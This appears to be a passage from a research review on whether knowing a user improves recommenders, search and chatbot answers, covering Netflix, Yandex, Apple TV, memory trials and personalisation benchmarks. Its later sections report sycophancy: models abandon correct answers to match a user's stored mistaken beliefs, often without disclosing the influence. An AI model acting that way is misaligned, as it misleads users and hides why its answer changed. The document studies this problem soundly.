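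The researchers then simulated other ways of choosing recommendations. Showing everyone the most popular titles would reduce engagement, the chance that a user watches anything on a given day, by 12%, and random recommendations would reduce it by 16%. A basic version of matrix factorisation, which infers tastes from patterns in who watched what and was Netflix's approach about ten years earlier, would reduce it by only 4%. This older method therefore achieves about two-thirds of the current system's gain over showing everyone the most popular titles.

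The 12% for Netflix and the 5% for Alibaba are much smaller than the 81% because they include what people find for themselves. Both are large for companies of this size, but they suggest that most people still find something to watch or buy when a product stops using personal data in its recommendations.

### Search, where the user types a few words

Someone who searches for "java" may want coffee, a programming language or an island. Yoganarasimhan (2020), in *Search Personalization Using Machine Learning*, tested how well a user's past searches and clicks could show which they want, using a month of data on 5.7 million users of the Russian search engine Yandex. She trained a model to reorder the first page of results and measured how far each clicked result was from its place in an ideal ranking. If a user clicked the third result and it should have been first, the error was two places.

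The new ranking reduced the average error by 9.43% and would have raised clicks on the top result by 3.5%. The gain was smallest when people used the search engine to reach a particular site, for example by typing "cnn", and largest when they wanted information and different people clicked on different pages. Queries that had led to clicks on ten or more pages gained over 18%.

Not all of this improvement came from knowing the individual. The model lost 53% of its improvement in ranking quality when Yoganarasimhan removed the features based on individual users' histories, and 33% when she removed the features pooled across all users. She tested the ranking only on past clicks, so live users might have reacted differently.

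*Personalizing Incremental Video Search with Hybrid Text and ID Embeddings* (Kanojiya, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes Apple's live test of an Apple TV search system that updates its results after every keystroke. The system represents each film or show as a vector, averages the vectors of what the user has watched, and favours titles whose vectors are close to that average. The researchers scored ranking quality from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the right titles appeared nearer the top.

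| What the user had typed | Ranking quality without watch history | With watch history | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 characters | 0.552 | 0.599 | 8.63% |
| More than 3 characters | 0.772 | 0.784 | 1.46% |

The improvement was about six times as large for short queries as for longer ones, as the spreadsheet example would predict. But short queries with watch history still did much worse than longer ones without it. The two rows contain different searches, so query length doesn't explain the whole gap, but the gap suggests that a few more typed letters can be more informative than a record of dozens of watched films.

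In the three-week live test, personalisation raised the rate at which users tapped a result by 1.14% and the rate at which they went on to play, buy or subscribe by 1.23%. Only users who had opted in to personalised recommendations were eligible. The gains per search are small but add up across a large service.

A company that has a user's history does not necessarily use it much. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) asked 200 Google users and 100 Bing users to run the same searches. Personalisation changed 11.7% of the results on Google and 15.8% on Bing. To find the cause, the researchers created accounts that differed in one respect at a time. Only location and being logged in had a measurable effect, while search and browsing history had none.

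This audit describes search engines of the 2010s, and it measured whether results differed, which does not show whether they improved. For example, after a search for "hawaii", a search for the clothing shop Urban Outfitters from a computer in Boston brought up shops in Hawaii as well as Boston.

### Longer histories and other kinds of data

Both Yoganarasimhan and Kanojiya and colleagues compared users with short and long histories.

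| Product and measure | Gain with a short history | Gain with a long history |
|---|---|---|
| Yandex, reduction in ranking error | 6.68% (at most 10 past searches) | about 12.5% (at least 100) |
| Apple TV, improvement in ranking quality | 2.13% (1–5 titles watched) | 4.37% (51–100) |

In both cases, roughly doubling the gain took at least ten times as much history. The extra history may not explain all of that increase, because people with long histories differ from people with short ones in other ways. On Apple TV, the ordinary ranking worked less well for people with long histories (0.680 compared with 0.733), which left more room for improvement.

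Learning from many users' pooled data follows a similar pattern. When Zielnicki and colleagues trained their Netflix model on a small fraction of the 2 million users, it predicted changes in viewing much less accurately. Adding users helped a lot at first, then less and less. One more user's data therefore adds little to a system that already has millions of users, though it may still improve that user's own recommendations.

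A new kind of data can be more useful than a longer record of the same kind, at least for a while. *The Privacy–Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization* (Mosaffa and Rafieian, 2026) compared exact location with the record of which ads a person had seen and clicked. The data came from a mobile-app advertising network in a large Asian country in 2015 and covered 10.3 million ad views by 439,157 users. The network chose ads partly at random, so the researchers could estimate how many clicks other ways of choosing them would have produced.

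| Data used to choose the ad | Estimated increase in click rate |
|---|---|
| Context only, such as the type of app and time of day | 20.4% |
| Context and location | 28.7% |
| Context and behaviour | 30.3% |
| Context, location and behaviour | 41.5% |

Almost half of the largest gain was possible without location or behaviour data. The value of location also changed as the network collected more data about a user. After one or two ads there was little behaviour data, so location contributed more. Between about 5 and 25 ads, each made the other more useful, and after 25 location added little.

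Mosaffa and Rafieian give the example of a New York Knicks basketball fan. Knowing that the fan is in New York helps an advertiser sell tickets to a home game, but it hardly matters to one that ships merchandise nationwide. Sharing location is also risky, because a few points on a map can be enough to identify someone. An ad network that keeps collecting location after the 25th ad prolongs that risk for very little gain in clicks.

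Used cars are a useful test because most people buy them too rarely to build up a purchase history. Gardete and Santos (2020), in *No data?*, studied 71,143 visitors to the US site Shift.com, which suggested three more cars whenever someone viewed one, based only on the car being viewed. They modelled how visitors respond to suggestions and simulated the profit from better ones, setting the profit from the site's existing system at 100.

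| Data used to choose the suggestions | Simulated profit |
|---|---|
| Cars viewed earlier | 93 |
| Cars viewed earlier and past suggestions | 102.7 |
| The car now on the screen | about 102 |
| All of these | 133 |

Past browsing alone did worse than the existing system. Gardete and Santos suggest that cars a shopper has already passed over may mostly show what the shopper does not want. But the history became valuable when the system also knew which car the shopper was looking at now. Combining the two raised profit by about a third, far more than either could alone.

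### From a catalogue to a conversation

These results support the idea that people differ and that their past behaviour reveals some of the differences. They are weaker evidence that knowing a user's history improves a chatbot's answers. Netflix has to choose from about 7,000 titles before the user has typed a word, whereas a chatbot usually receives at least a sentence describing what the user wants. That makes a chatbot more like Apple's search box after the third character, where watch history added only 1.46%. A chatbot can also ask the user a question, which a home page rarely does.

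The used-car case suggests the opposite: a request can make history more useful by showing which part of it matters. The underwater photographer's request to ChatGPT about automatic flash was clear, but the right equipment depended on a camera that the request did not mention. Even a long request can leave out a fact like this, while one as short as "What is the capital of Peru?" can be complete. The gain from history should therefore depend less on the length of a request than on whether it leaves out something that would change the answer.

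Chatbots also present their guesses differently from search engines. If a search engine wrongly ranks the programming language above the island, the user can look further down the page. A chatbot often gives only one answer, so it matters more whether the guess is right. It can reduce the risk by explaining the steps for both Excel and Google Sheets. This is even better than asking which one the user has, if the extra reading lowers the answer's value to the user by less than 0.05.

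So a chatbot should gain little from a user's history when the request is complete, and more when the request lacks a fact that the history contains. We can't learn from search, shopping and video how common each kind of request is, and none of these studies used records of conversations with an assistant. Measuring the gain directly requires experiments with chatbots.

### What clicks and sales leave out

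The studies also mostly measured outcomes that matter to companies, such as sales, clicks on advertisements and, in Gardete and Santos, the seller's profit. A sale counts the same whether the buyer is delighted with the product or returns it a week later, and a click may benefit the advertiser more than the person who clicked.

Recommendations can also create the demand they appear to satisfy. When Alibaba's algorithm could no longer use personal data, it showed customers about 300% more groceries and furniture. Customers then looked at 20% more of these products through search, and the increase included people who had shown little interest in them before. Some may have found something useful and others may have bought things they did not need, but sales figures do not distinguish between these cases.

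On Netflix, someone who receives a recommendation for a title is much more likely to watch it than an average user who does not. Zielnicki and colleagues attribute 51.3% of this difference to Netflix recommending titles to people who were already more likely to watch them. Another 6.8% comes from the effect a recommendation would have on anyone, and 41.9% from choosing people who respond to it especially strongly. A company that credited its recommendations with the whole difference would overestimate their effect by roughly a factor of two.

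Even when recommendations do cause people to watch more, the extra viewing doesn't necessarily benefit them. Zielnicki and colleagues argue that people who keep their subscriptions are probably better off, but decline to make precise claims about the value to users. The problem is at least as serious for chatbots, because a user who sends ten messages may be enjoying the conversation or still trying to get a usable answer.

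## Do people prefer a chatbot's answers when it knows them?

In tests with real users, people sometimes prefer a chatbot that has information about them, but the preference is usually small and depends on how the chatbot uses the information. In some tests, people preferred the answers of a model that had no information about them.

The best evidence comes from five experiments. They cover people's ratings of answers, surveys, memory of past chats and, in one case, data from a wearable ring. None tested an assistant that reads the user's email, browsing history or purchase records.

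### Ratings compared with a written profile

In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 people, from 52 countries, whose ratings of chatbots they had collected in 2023. Each person had conversations on four subjects: anything they liked, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing. They wrote an opening message, saw answers from four models side by side without knowing which was which, and picked the best. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes and rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

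The first model was trained on each participant's own ratings, and the second on everyone's pooled ratings. The third was the generic model that both started from, and the fourth was given a text profile of the participant before answering.

| Model | Rating, compared with the generic model | Share of trials in which people picked its first answer | Weekly price people would pay, compared with the generic model |
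|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the user's own ratings | +5.8 | 31.8% | +$0.43 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | +4.3 | 28.5% | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 0 | 22.0% | 0 |
| Reads a text profile | −3.6 | 17.7% | −$0.22 |

Training on the user's own ratings added only 1.5 points to the gain from pooled training, so about three-quarters of the improvement did not depend on knowing the user.

The results were similar when participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model, up to $10. They said they would pay about $22 a year more for the model trained on their own ratings than for the generic one, but only about $5 a year more than for the model trained on pooled ratings, and the $5 difference could be due to chance. Nobody had to pay, so the true amounts could be lower.

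Part of the preference was for longer answers. First answers averaged 355 characters from the two models trained on ratings, 306 from the generic model and 262 from the one with a text profile. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would pick an answer by 1.57. These figures can be used to estimate roughly how well each model would have done if only length mattered.

| Model | Odds that people pick its first answer, relative to the generic model | Odds that length alone would predict |
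|---|---|---|
| Trained on the user's own ratings | 1.46 | 1.25 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| Reads a text profile | 0.80 | 0.82 |

By this estimate, length explains nearly all of the text profile's poor result and most of the advantage of pooled training, but only about half of the advantage of training on the user's own ratings. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length themselves, the model trained on the user's own ratings still had a significant lead over the generic one, which is some evidence that those ratings carried useful information.

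The result for text profiles is the most relevant to products on the market, which typically personalise through the prompt, but it is weak evidence about those products. The experiment used small open models, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and Kirk and colleagues did not optimise the prompts. They expect the method to work better with the strongest models.

Ratings also depended on what was in the profile. Participants rated the model 52 on average when it had the purely demographic profile, and 59 when it had the fuller one. The generic model must have averaged about 59 too, since it scored 5.8 points below the best model's 65. So the fuller profile seems to have made little difference, while the demographic one lowered ratings.

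Participants also said which model seemed to know them. Their answers put the four models in the same order as their preferences did, so the model with a written profile of them seemed the least personalised. People may call an answer personal because they like it. If so, users saying in a survey that an assistant "gets" them is poor evidence that it is using their data well.

### Answers to people's own questions

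*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test that is closer to everyday use. Its 87 participants each used a prompt in their own ChatGPT account to produce a profile, a list of preferences and 100 of their recent requests. They could edit the result, and added events from the past month by hand.

For each request, the researchers retrieved the nine entries closest to it in meaning. They had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 answer the request twice, once with these entries and once without. Participants saw the two answers side by side and chose the one they would rather receive.

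The researchers also varied the model's instructions. Under conservative instructions, the model used memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer. Under ordinary instructions, it used them where they were relevant and appropriate, and under aggressive ones, whenever possible.

| Instructions and model | Preferred the answer with memory | About the same | Preferred the answer without memory |
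|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 43.3% | 16.1% | 40.6% |
| Ordinary | 38.7% | 19.4% | 41.9% |
| Aggressive | 34.6% | 16.2% | 49.3% |
| Ordinary, GPT-5.2 only | 44.1% | 21.1% | 34.9% |
| Ordinary, Claude Opus 5 only | 48.1% | 15.4% | 36.5% |
| Ordinary, Gemini 3.1 Pro only | 30.7% | 9.8% | 59.5% |

The narrow loss under ordinary instructions means little, because it amounts to only about nine judgements if the 821 in the results were spread evenly over the three instructions. Individual choices were also unstable. When ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they favoured the same answer only 68% of the time.

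With the same instructions, memory made GPT's and Claude's answers more popular but Gemini's much less popular. The average across the three models therefore does not show the gain for two of them, and the same memories can help or harm depending on the model.

These percentages do not describe the average request. A language model compared the answers to each participant's 100 requests, and the researchers kept only the 15 pairs in which memory had made the largest substantive difference. For most of the other 85 requests, memory presumably changed the answer less, so a user would have had less reason to prefer either version.

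The pool also left out requests that depended on an earlier conversation, such as asking ChatGPT to "make the second paragraph shorter, like last time", which it can't answer usefully without memory. The test is therefore a good test of whether memory improves answers to requests that already make sense without it, but a poor test of memory as a whole.

Outside raters reached a similar verdict in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026). Three people compared generic answers with answers that used facts from real users' chats, and judged 54.6% of the personalised ones to be no better. The raters had already picked out which facts were relevant to each request. The best models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored only slightly above neutral. But the raters were judging for strangers, and the requests came from a separate dataset, so the raters may have missed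 benefits the users would have noticed.

### Four months with a diary chatbot

A single comparison can't show whether a chatbot's memory becomes more valuable the longer someone uses it. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) followed 40 people who kept a diary by talking to a chatbot called Luke from November 2025 to February 2026. Luke ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Users rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7 after each of 1,872 sessions.

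The researchers randomly assigned each session one of seven kinds of memory. The most basic was a summary of earlier conversations. The other six added to this summary, either by placing past messages in the prompt or by retrieving the ones that seemed relevant. The fullest version gave the model every past message.

More memory made the model far better at answering direct questions about the past but barely changed users' satisfaction. On existing tests of recall, its score rose from 19.7% with only a summary to 70.1% with every past message. Average satisfaction with every kind of memory was within 0.06 standard deviations of the average with the summary alone, where a standard deviation measures how much a user's ratings typically vary from session to session. The fullest memory also used 22 times as much input text, and replies took 3.3 seconds, compared with 1.9.

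In the experiment, adding detail to a summary did not make these users more satisfied. This doesn't mean that memory is useless, because every user's chatbot had some. A short summary may already provide most of the benefit, which would fit the diminishing returns from longer histories in search and video.

The model also often failed to use facts from earlier conversations. In one session, a user planned to relax with the music Luke had recommended. When asked directly, the model could name the artists, including Bruno Mars and Ryuichi Sakamoto, but in the conversation it replied only that this sounded like a perfect way to unwind. Sumida and colleagues collected 72 such references to earlier conversations and wrote questions about the facts involved. With every past message available, the model answered 78.8% of the questions correctly but mentioned only 7.9% of the same facts in its conversational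 replies.

A good reply doesn't need to mention every fact, so the gap between these two figures exaggerates the failure. But even on a more lenient measure, which required only that the reply show any memory of the subject, the model passed just 22.2% of the time.

These seem to be the moments when memory matters to users. In the 48 such sessions with usable ratings, satisfaction was 0.56 standard deviations higher when the model showed that it remembered. One user returned from Vienna and said the plan they had made with Luke had worked. Luke replied with details of the trip, including the schnitzel. Another user asked whether Luke remembered their conversation about Brittany, and it replied that they had never talked about Brittany.

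This result is much less secure than the one on overall satisfaction. It comes from only 16 users, and the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.98. The researchers also did not control when the model remembered, so a user in a good mood might write messages that are easier to respond to and give higher ratings.

Users did not measurably benefit when Luke brought up the past without a cue, and they continued the subject in only 19 of 64 cases. Luke's timing was bad in eight cases, for example because it interrupted a new subject. Satisfaction in those sessions was about half a standard deviation below the user's average.

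### Five days of relationship advice

In the largest of the five experiments, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026, *Tailored to you*). The researchers work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells a personalised assistant, so they had no obvious reason to look for disappointing results.

Everyone first completed a long survey about their life, personality and hobbies. The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups. One group's chatbot received a summary of the survey, another's received summaries of the previous days' conversations, and the control group's received neither.

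Both personalised groups gave the chatbot clearly higher ratings than the control group did for how well it knew them and tailored its answers. But they did not find it more useful or competent, or its responses more appropriate. Ratings of usefulness and competence rose over the five days in all three groups, including the one whose chatbot started each day with no information about the user. A company that added memory and saw its ratings rise over the following week could easily credit memory for an improvement that came from users getting used to the chatbot.

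After the first session, people in the personalised groups were less willing to accept and act on the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 standard deviations in the memory group and 0.41 in the survey group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know someone too early may feel intrusive. This could explain only the survey group's result, because the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. Both groups' chatbots had the same instructions on how to personalise, which the researchers acknowledge may have caused the difference. Willingness to take advice then rose in every group, and fastest in the survey group.

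The number of personal details in people's messages grew faster in the memory group than in the control group, although the memory group did not describe their conversations as more intimate. If the effect is real, giving a chatbot memory increases the amount of personal data it collects, and its users may not realise it.

The trial has two limits as a test of usefulness. Each person used only one chatbot, so nobody could compare its answers with the alternative's. Side-by-side comparisons, like the one by Kirk and colleagues, can reveal differences that people would not notice in normal use. The researchers also chose the sample size to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, so they could have missed a smaller benefit. Still, an earlier trial led by Kirk, which Akbulut and colleagues cite, also found that access to past chats did not make a chatbot more appealing or improve its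 users' wellbeing.

### A chatbot that reads data from a ring

Memory of past chats can only contain what users have typed, whereas a sensor can record things they never mention or don't know, such as how badly they slept compared with usual. In *MEM-STRESS*, Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether sensor data helps a chatbot that supports people with everyday stress.

Sixty adults from a university community used the chatbot every two days for four weeks. For 30 of them, it combined summaries of past chats with data from an Oura ring, which measures sleep, heart rate and activity. The chatbot compared each measurement with the user's own average and put the changes into plain language. For the other 30, it remembered only past chats.

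| Outcome | With ring data | Past chats only |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the chatbot's tailored responses | 44.4% | 14.3% |
| Agreed that it understood their situation accurately | 62.1% | 39.3% |
| Found its suggestions generic or repetitive | 63.0% | 57.1% |
| Stress score at the start and in the 12th session (out of 40) | 23.9, then 20.5 | 22.4, then 21.6 |

Only the difference in praise for tailored responses was statistically significant. People with the ring felt that the chatbot was more personal, but they did not think its advice was better. One reason may be that both chatbots chose from the same list of 48 coping skills. The ring data could help the chatbot pick a skill, such as a body-calming exercise when the user's heart rate was high, but it could not add skills to the list.

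Stress fell more in the ring group, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance. The ring group also started with slightly higher stress, so part of its improvement may have been a return to normal. And the researchers did not assign people to groups at random. They recruited the ring group partly with a flyer inviting people to try a smart ring, which may have attracted people already keen on the technology.

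Some users learned something they could not have told the chatbot themselves. One discovered that poor sleep was behind their daily stress. But 48.1% of the ring group reported problems with the sensor or tracking. The ring logged some runs as swimming, and one user who had slept well said the chatbot kept saying they had not, even though the ring's sleep score was high. A sensor therefore adds both information and errors, and this study was too small to show which matters more.

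### Why simulated users and automatic judges are unreliable

Most research on personalisation does not involve its intended users. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) looked at 31 personalisation papers from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, and found that only two included studies with real end users. Researchers more often have a language model play the user, judge the answers, or both, which is much cheaper.

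Kirk and colleagues tested this shortcut by repeating their experiment with simulated participants. They gave GPT-4o each person's demographics, values and stated preferences, and had it play that person. The simulation put the four models in the right order overall, but it was bad at predicting individuals:

| Who chose the favourite of the four models | Matched the real person's favourite |
|---|---|
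| Random guess | 25% |
| Simulated user, after holding its own conversations | 32.3% |
| Simulated user, after reading the real person's conversations | 40.1% |
| The real person, going by their own ratings | 68.8% |

Personalisation depends on predicting individuals, so this is a serious failure. When the simulated users read the real conversations, they also preferred training on pooled ratings to training on the person's own. Real people slightly preferred training on their own ratings, so the simulation was wrong about whether knowing the individual helps.

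Some of the simulated users' errors came from the order in which the models were listed, not from the answers. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the first model listed as the best 44.9% of the time and the last only 7.2% of the time. Real people showed only a slight preference for the last position.

Simulated users are also likely to make personalisation look better than it is. They volunteer more about themselves than real people and tend to repeat their profiles word for word, which makes it easier for a system to find personal facts to use. A real user is more likely to type "dinner ideas" than to say they are a vegetarian teacher on a tight budget. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) reports that simulated users also write longer and more readable messages, ask for different kinds of help and are more easily satisfied.

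Models learn about users less reliably from real conversations than from synthetic ones. Zhang and colleagues found that an additional 22% of the facts a model extracted from real conversations were doubtful or wrong. For instance, a model might conclude from a single translation request that the user is learning French.

Automatic judges have a different bias. They reward answers for using personal information whether or not it helps. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared two of these judges with real users on pairs of answers, one with memory and one without, where the user had a clear preference. Users chose the answer with memory 45.0% of the time, compared with 67.2% for GPT-5.2 and 81.1% for Skywork, a model built to score answers. GPT-5.2 made the same choice as users on 58.1% of pairs, barely better than the 55.0% it would have scored by always choosing the answer without memory.

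Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern. Language models marked 40–60% of the facts about a user as relevant to a request, while people marked about 20%. Several open models also gave higher scores to answers that explicitly mentioned a personal fact, with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning", but this made little difference to people. The models that used such phrases most often also tended to favour them most when scoring answers. This comparison covered only five models, but it suggests that companies that use models' scores to train other models may end up with assistants that needlessly mention what they know about the user.

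Balepur and colleagues built a research tool that infers a scholar's interests from papers the scholar selects, then suggests ways to tailor a report. In their automatic tests, the judges picked personalised suggestions over generic ones more than 90% of the time, but in an early trial, five real users liked about 60% of each kind. All five preferred the finished personalised reports to generic ones, but they had chosen how the tool should tailor their reports, which may explain some of the preference.

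A later study with 21 users revealed nine kinds of error that the automatic tests had missed, such as profiles that overstated the user's expertise. When the researchers asked language models to predict which outputs the users would find satisfactory, the models never did better than always guessing the most common response.

Automatic judges can improve when they are trained on real users' choices. The best model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was trained this way and predicted 72.8% of the clear preferences of people it had not seen before. That is close to the consistency of users themselves, who repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences after three days. Training still requires choices from real users, so this method reduces the need for human studies but doesn't remove it.

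### Where memory helps and where it adds nothing

The five experiments are easier to reconcile if memory matters a lot for a few requests and hardly at all for the rest. Sumida and colleagues found that users or Luke clearly referred to past conversations in only about 3.5% of sessions. If good use of memory raised satisfaction by 0.56 standard deviations in those sessions and had no effect in the others, the average gain over all sessions would be 0.035 × 0.56, or about 0.02 standard deviations. An experiment with 29 usable participants could not detect a gain that small.

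The 3.5% is a minimum because it counts only explicit references to earlier conversations. A request for a restaurant may depend on the user's diet without mentioning a previous chat. The figure also comes from a diary, and someone who works with an assistant on the same project every day would probably refer to earlier conversations much more often.

Memory helps most clearly when the user returns to something they have already discussed, as with the Vienna trip or a student who wants to resume yesterday's revision. These requests make little sense without the earlier conversation, so even a limited memory can be much better than none.

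Memory also saves people from repeating themselves. In 62 of the 72 moments that Sumida and colleagues collected, the user mentioned something again, often with a phrase like "as I mentioned before". In sessions that continued earlier subjects, satisfaction was lower when users wrote longer messages. This may be because people dislike explaining the same thing twice, but people may also write more when they are upset.

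A third likely benefit is that the chatbot can respect a user's constraints, such as a nut allergy or which camera they own. The argument is strong, because an answer that ignores these constraints may be useless or dangerous. But there is little direct evidence, since none of the five experiments tested such requests separately. The closest support comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, which found that users were more likely to prefer the answer with memory when the memories were relevant to the request and justified the model's assumptions about the user.

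As with search, memory adds little when users provide the relevant information themselves, and they could do so in many of the experiments' conversations. Kirk and colleagues asked people to discuss their values or a controversial issue, and participants in Google DeepMind's trial could describe their own relationships in as much detail as they wanted.

None of the five experiments compared answers that used memory with answers to the same request when the user typed in the relevant facts, so they can't show how much of any benefit comes from tracking. A user can easily type in the facts about a diet, but not those about months of work on a novel.

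The benefit may also grow as models improve. With only a summary of past chats, GPT-4.1-mini picked up on 23.6% of users' references to the past, and the stronger GPT-5.5 picked up on 53.4%. Sumida and colleagues measured this on recorded conversations, so they don't know whether users would have been more satisfied. All the models in these experiments are older than the best ones available in December 2026.

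### Evidence from products in use

OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic could each answer this question better than any of these experiments. They could switch memory off for a random sample of consenting users, then compare how often people with and without memory correct an answer, repeat a fact or finish a task. None of these companies appears to have published such a test for its assistant, although Netflix and Apple have published similar tests of their recommendations and search.

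The only public figures from a working product come from Heero, an app for practising languages. Zeppieri (2025) reports in *MMAG* that after Heero began to remember users' goals and past conversations, retention rose by 20% over four weeks and the average conversation became 30% longer. Language learning is a promising use for memory, because a tutor who remembers what a learner is preparing for can choose better exercises.

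However, Zeppieri describes a change over time but no control group, so other improvements to the app or a different mix of users could have produced the same figures. Longer conversations, like extra viewing on Netflix, don't necessarily mean that users are better off.

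## When does knowing the user make answers worse?

Information about a user makes an answer worse when the information is wrong or the model applies it where it does not help. Researchers have built tests to provoke these mistakes, and models often fail them. Most of the tests use invented users and deliberately difficult requests, so they show how personalisation can go wrong but not how often it does in everyday use. The tests cover preferences, profiles and past chats, and very little evidence exists on whether email, browsing or sensor data cause the same failures.

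### Irrelevant facts

Suppose someone who likes music with a strong rhythm asks an assistant for something to help them sleep. The memory system retrieves this preference, which is accurate but no use for this request, and the model recommends fast tracks.

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) use this example in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* to introduce RPEval, a test of whether models ignore a preference when they should. They gave each model a request and one preference, and asked whether the preference should shape all, part or none of the answer. When the right choice was none, people chose it 86% of the time, while the four models chose it only 6% to 38% of the time, despite instructions to consider whether the preference applied.

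The researchers argue that stronger models are worse at this because they attend more closely to everything in the prompt. GPT-5 scored lower than the older GPT-4.1 (12% compared with 28%), but the smallest model scored lowest, so the evidence for a trend is weak.

In *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini answered questions unrelated to the user's interests. It scored 99.9 out of 100 for avoiding needless personal references when it had no memory, and between 38 and 78 with four memory systems. The near-perfect score is expected, since a model without memory has no personal facts to mention. Scores were lower with memory because the systems retrieved entries even when none resembled the question, and the models then gave these entries more than twice as much weight as the question, after adjusting for length. Across all of OP-Bench, which also covers sycophancy and repetitive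 answers, memory lowered scores by 26% to 61%.

Newer models still have this problem. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,227 pairs of situations. The user's preference and request were the same in both situations, but the preference should have guided only one of the answers. In one pair, a user who refuses any coffee except hand-poured single-origin asked what to buy at a market. Claude Opus 5 sensibly recommended hand-poured coffee when the user had plenty of credit. When the user could afford only coffee from the self-service urn, it told them to skip the urn and get coffee at another shop later.

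The models applied the preference in both situations in 71–92% of pairs, and gave two suitable answers in only 4–18%. They did better when choosing from four ready-made replies, getting 24–66% of pairs right. Claude Opus 5 chose the urn coffee in the multiple-choice version, so a model can pick a reply that rightly sets a preference aside and still follow that preference when writing its own answer. The 4–18% leaves out pairs in which an answer covered both possibilities, such as one drink for someone alone and another for someone with company. Users might be happy with such an answer, so the figure may understate how well the models did.

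### Answers that leave out good options

Even a preference that is relevant to a question can crowd out other good answers. In an experiment described in TechCrunch's *How memory tools can make AI models worse* (2026), the AI company Writer recorded that a user's favourite book was *Station Eleven*, then asked models to name a best-selling dystopian book. The models became far more likely to name *Station Eleven*. The experiment was part of an early version of *Recalling Too Well*, which measured how often answers to a range of creative requests matched a stored preference.

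| What GPT-4.1-mini knew about the user | Answers that matched the stored preference |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.8% |
| The earlier conversation | 47.3% |
| Zep's memories | 57.1% |
| Mem0's memories | 87.3% |

Zep's *Sycophancy is a design choice*, a reply to Writer, objects that this measure counts recommending a user's favourite dystopian novel as bias, even when the user asks for one. The objection is reasonable when the aim is to match users' tastes, but someone who has already read *Station Eleven* gains little from having it recommended.

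Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured what personalised answers leave out. They collected models' suggestions for 50 invented people, who each made the same 100 requests for advice, and marked which suggestions would be useful to each person. They generated each answer 20 times to see which useful suggestions were repeatedly missing. Across 13 models, information about the user worsened the results by 41.7% on average. Users are unlikely to notice, because they can't see the missing options.

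Style preferences can remove content too. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that a stored style preference led models to omit safety information from later answers on unrelated subjects. Someone who once asked for shorter emails might therefore miss a warning about a medicine.

### Agreement with the user's views

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user in ways that make answers less accurate. Memory can prolong sycophancy, because a stored opinion may affect answers long after the user expressed it.

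In *The Price of Agreement*, another Writer paper, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on questions about companies' financial filings, adding an invented user profile with beliefs that pointed to a wrong answer. A model might correctly conclude that a company needs a lot of capital and loses many customers, then change its answer to fit the user's mistaken view. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83% to 24%. Neutral information had little effect on either model.

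These are worst cases, since every profile contradicted the right answer. Accuracy usually fell less when the models fetched the profile with a tool, as they might with a memory system, but their answers also mentioned its influence less often. On a harder set of tasks that required models to find the documents themselves, at least 95% of the wrong answers from each of four of the eight models didn't mention the profile's influence, so a user would have had almost no sign that anything was wrong.

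A more accurate picture of the user can make this problem worse. In research led by Shomik Jain, a graduate student at MIT, mirroring of users' views increased only when the models could accurately infer those views from the conversation.

### Mistakes that persist

An assistant may correct a user's mistake and still repeat it later. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), the full version of the other Writer paper, simulated users who held a mistaken belief and discussed it with an assistant. A memory system processed the conversation, and a model then answered a related question. The researchers measured how often models gave the user's wrong answer to questions they had answered correctly without any context.

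On moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched 1.6% of the time when it had the original conversation and 40.2% when it had Mem0's memories. The effect was much smaller on science and medicine, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%, depending on the memory system.

Much of the damage happens when the system extracts memories. Mem0's instructions limit extraction to facts in the user's messages, so it stores the false claim and discards the assistant's correction. On the moral questions, its rate was 42.1% when the assistant had pushed back and 43.7% when it had been supportive. The rate fell to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake.

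Zep objects that these tests prompted models to answer "solely" from the memories, so some of the apparent sycophancy was just models following that instruction. Bensal and colleagues compared different prompts, so the objection can be checked for the moral questions.

| What the model received | Minimal prompt | Memory prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted memories | 27.7% | 31.2% |

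The memory prompt made the results worse, but even with a minimal prompt, the extracted memories more than doubled the rate. When the user's stored belief was right, memory also corrected 72–87% of the model's initially wrong answers to moral questions.

An assistant can also store its own mistakes. In an example from *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026), a user asks about the atmosphere at a book club discussion of *The Poppy War*. The system's top three results are all copies of a useless old reply to the same question, which says only that there is no information about a storytelling workshop. Outdated facts cause similar trouble, as with ChatGPT's restaurant suggestions for a user who had already left Singapore.

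### Facts that cross from one part of life to another

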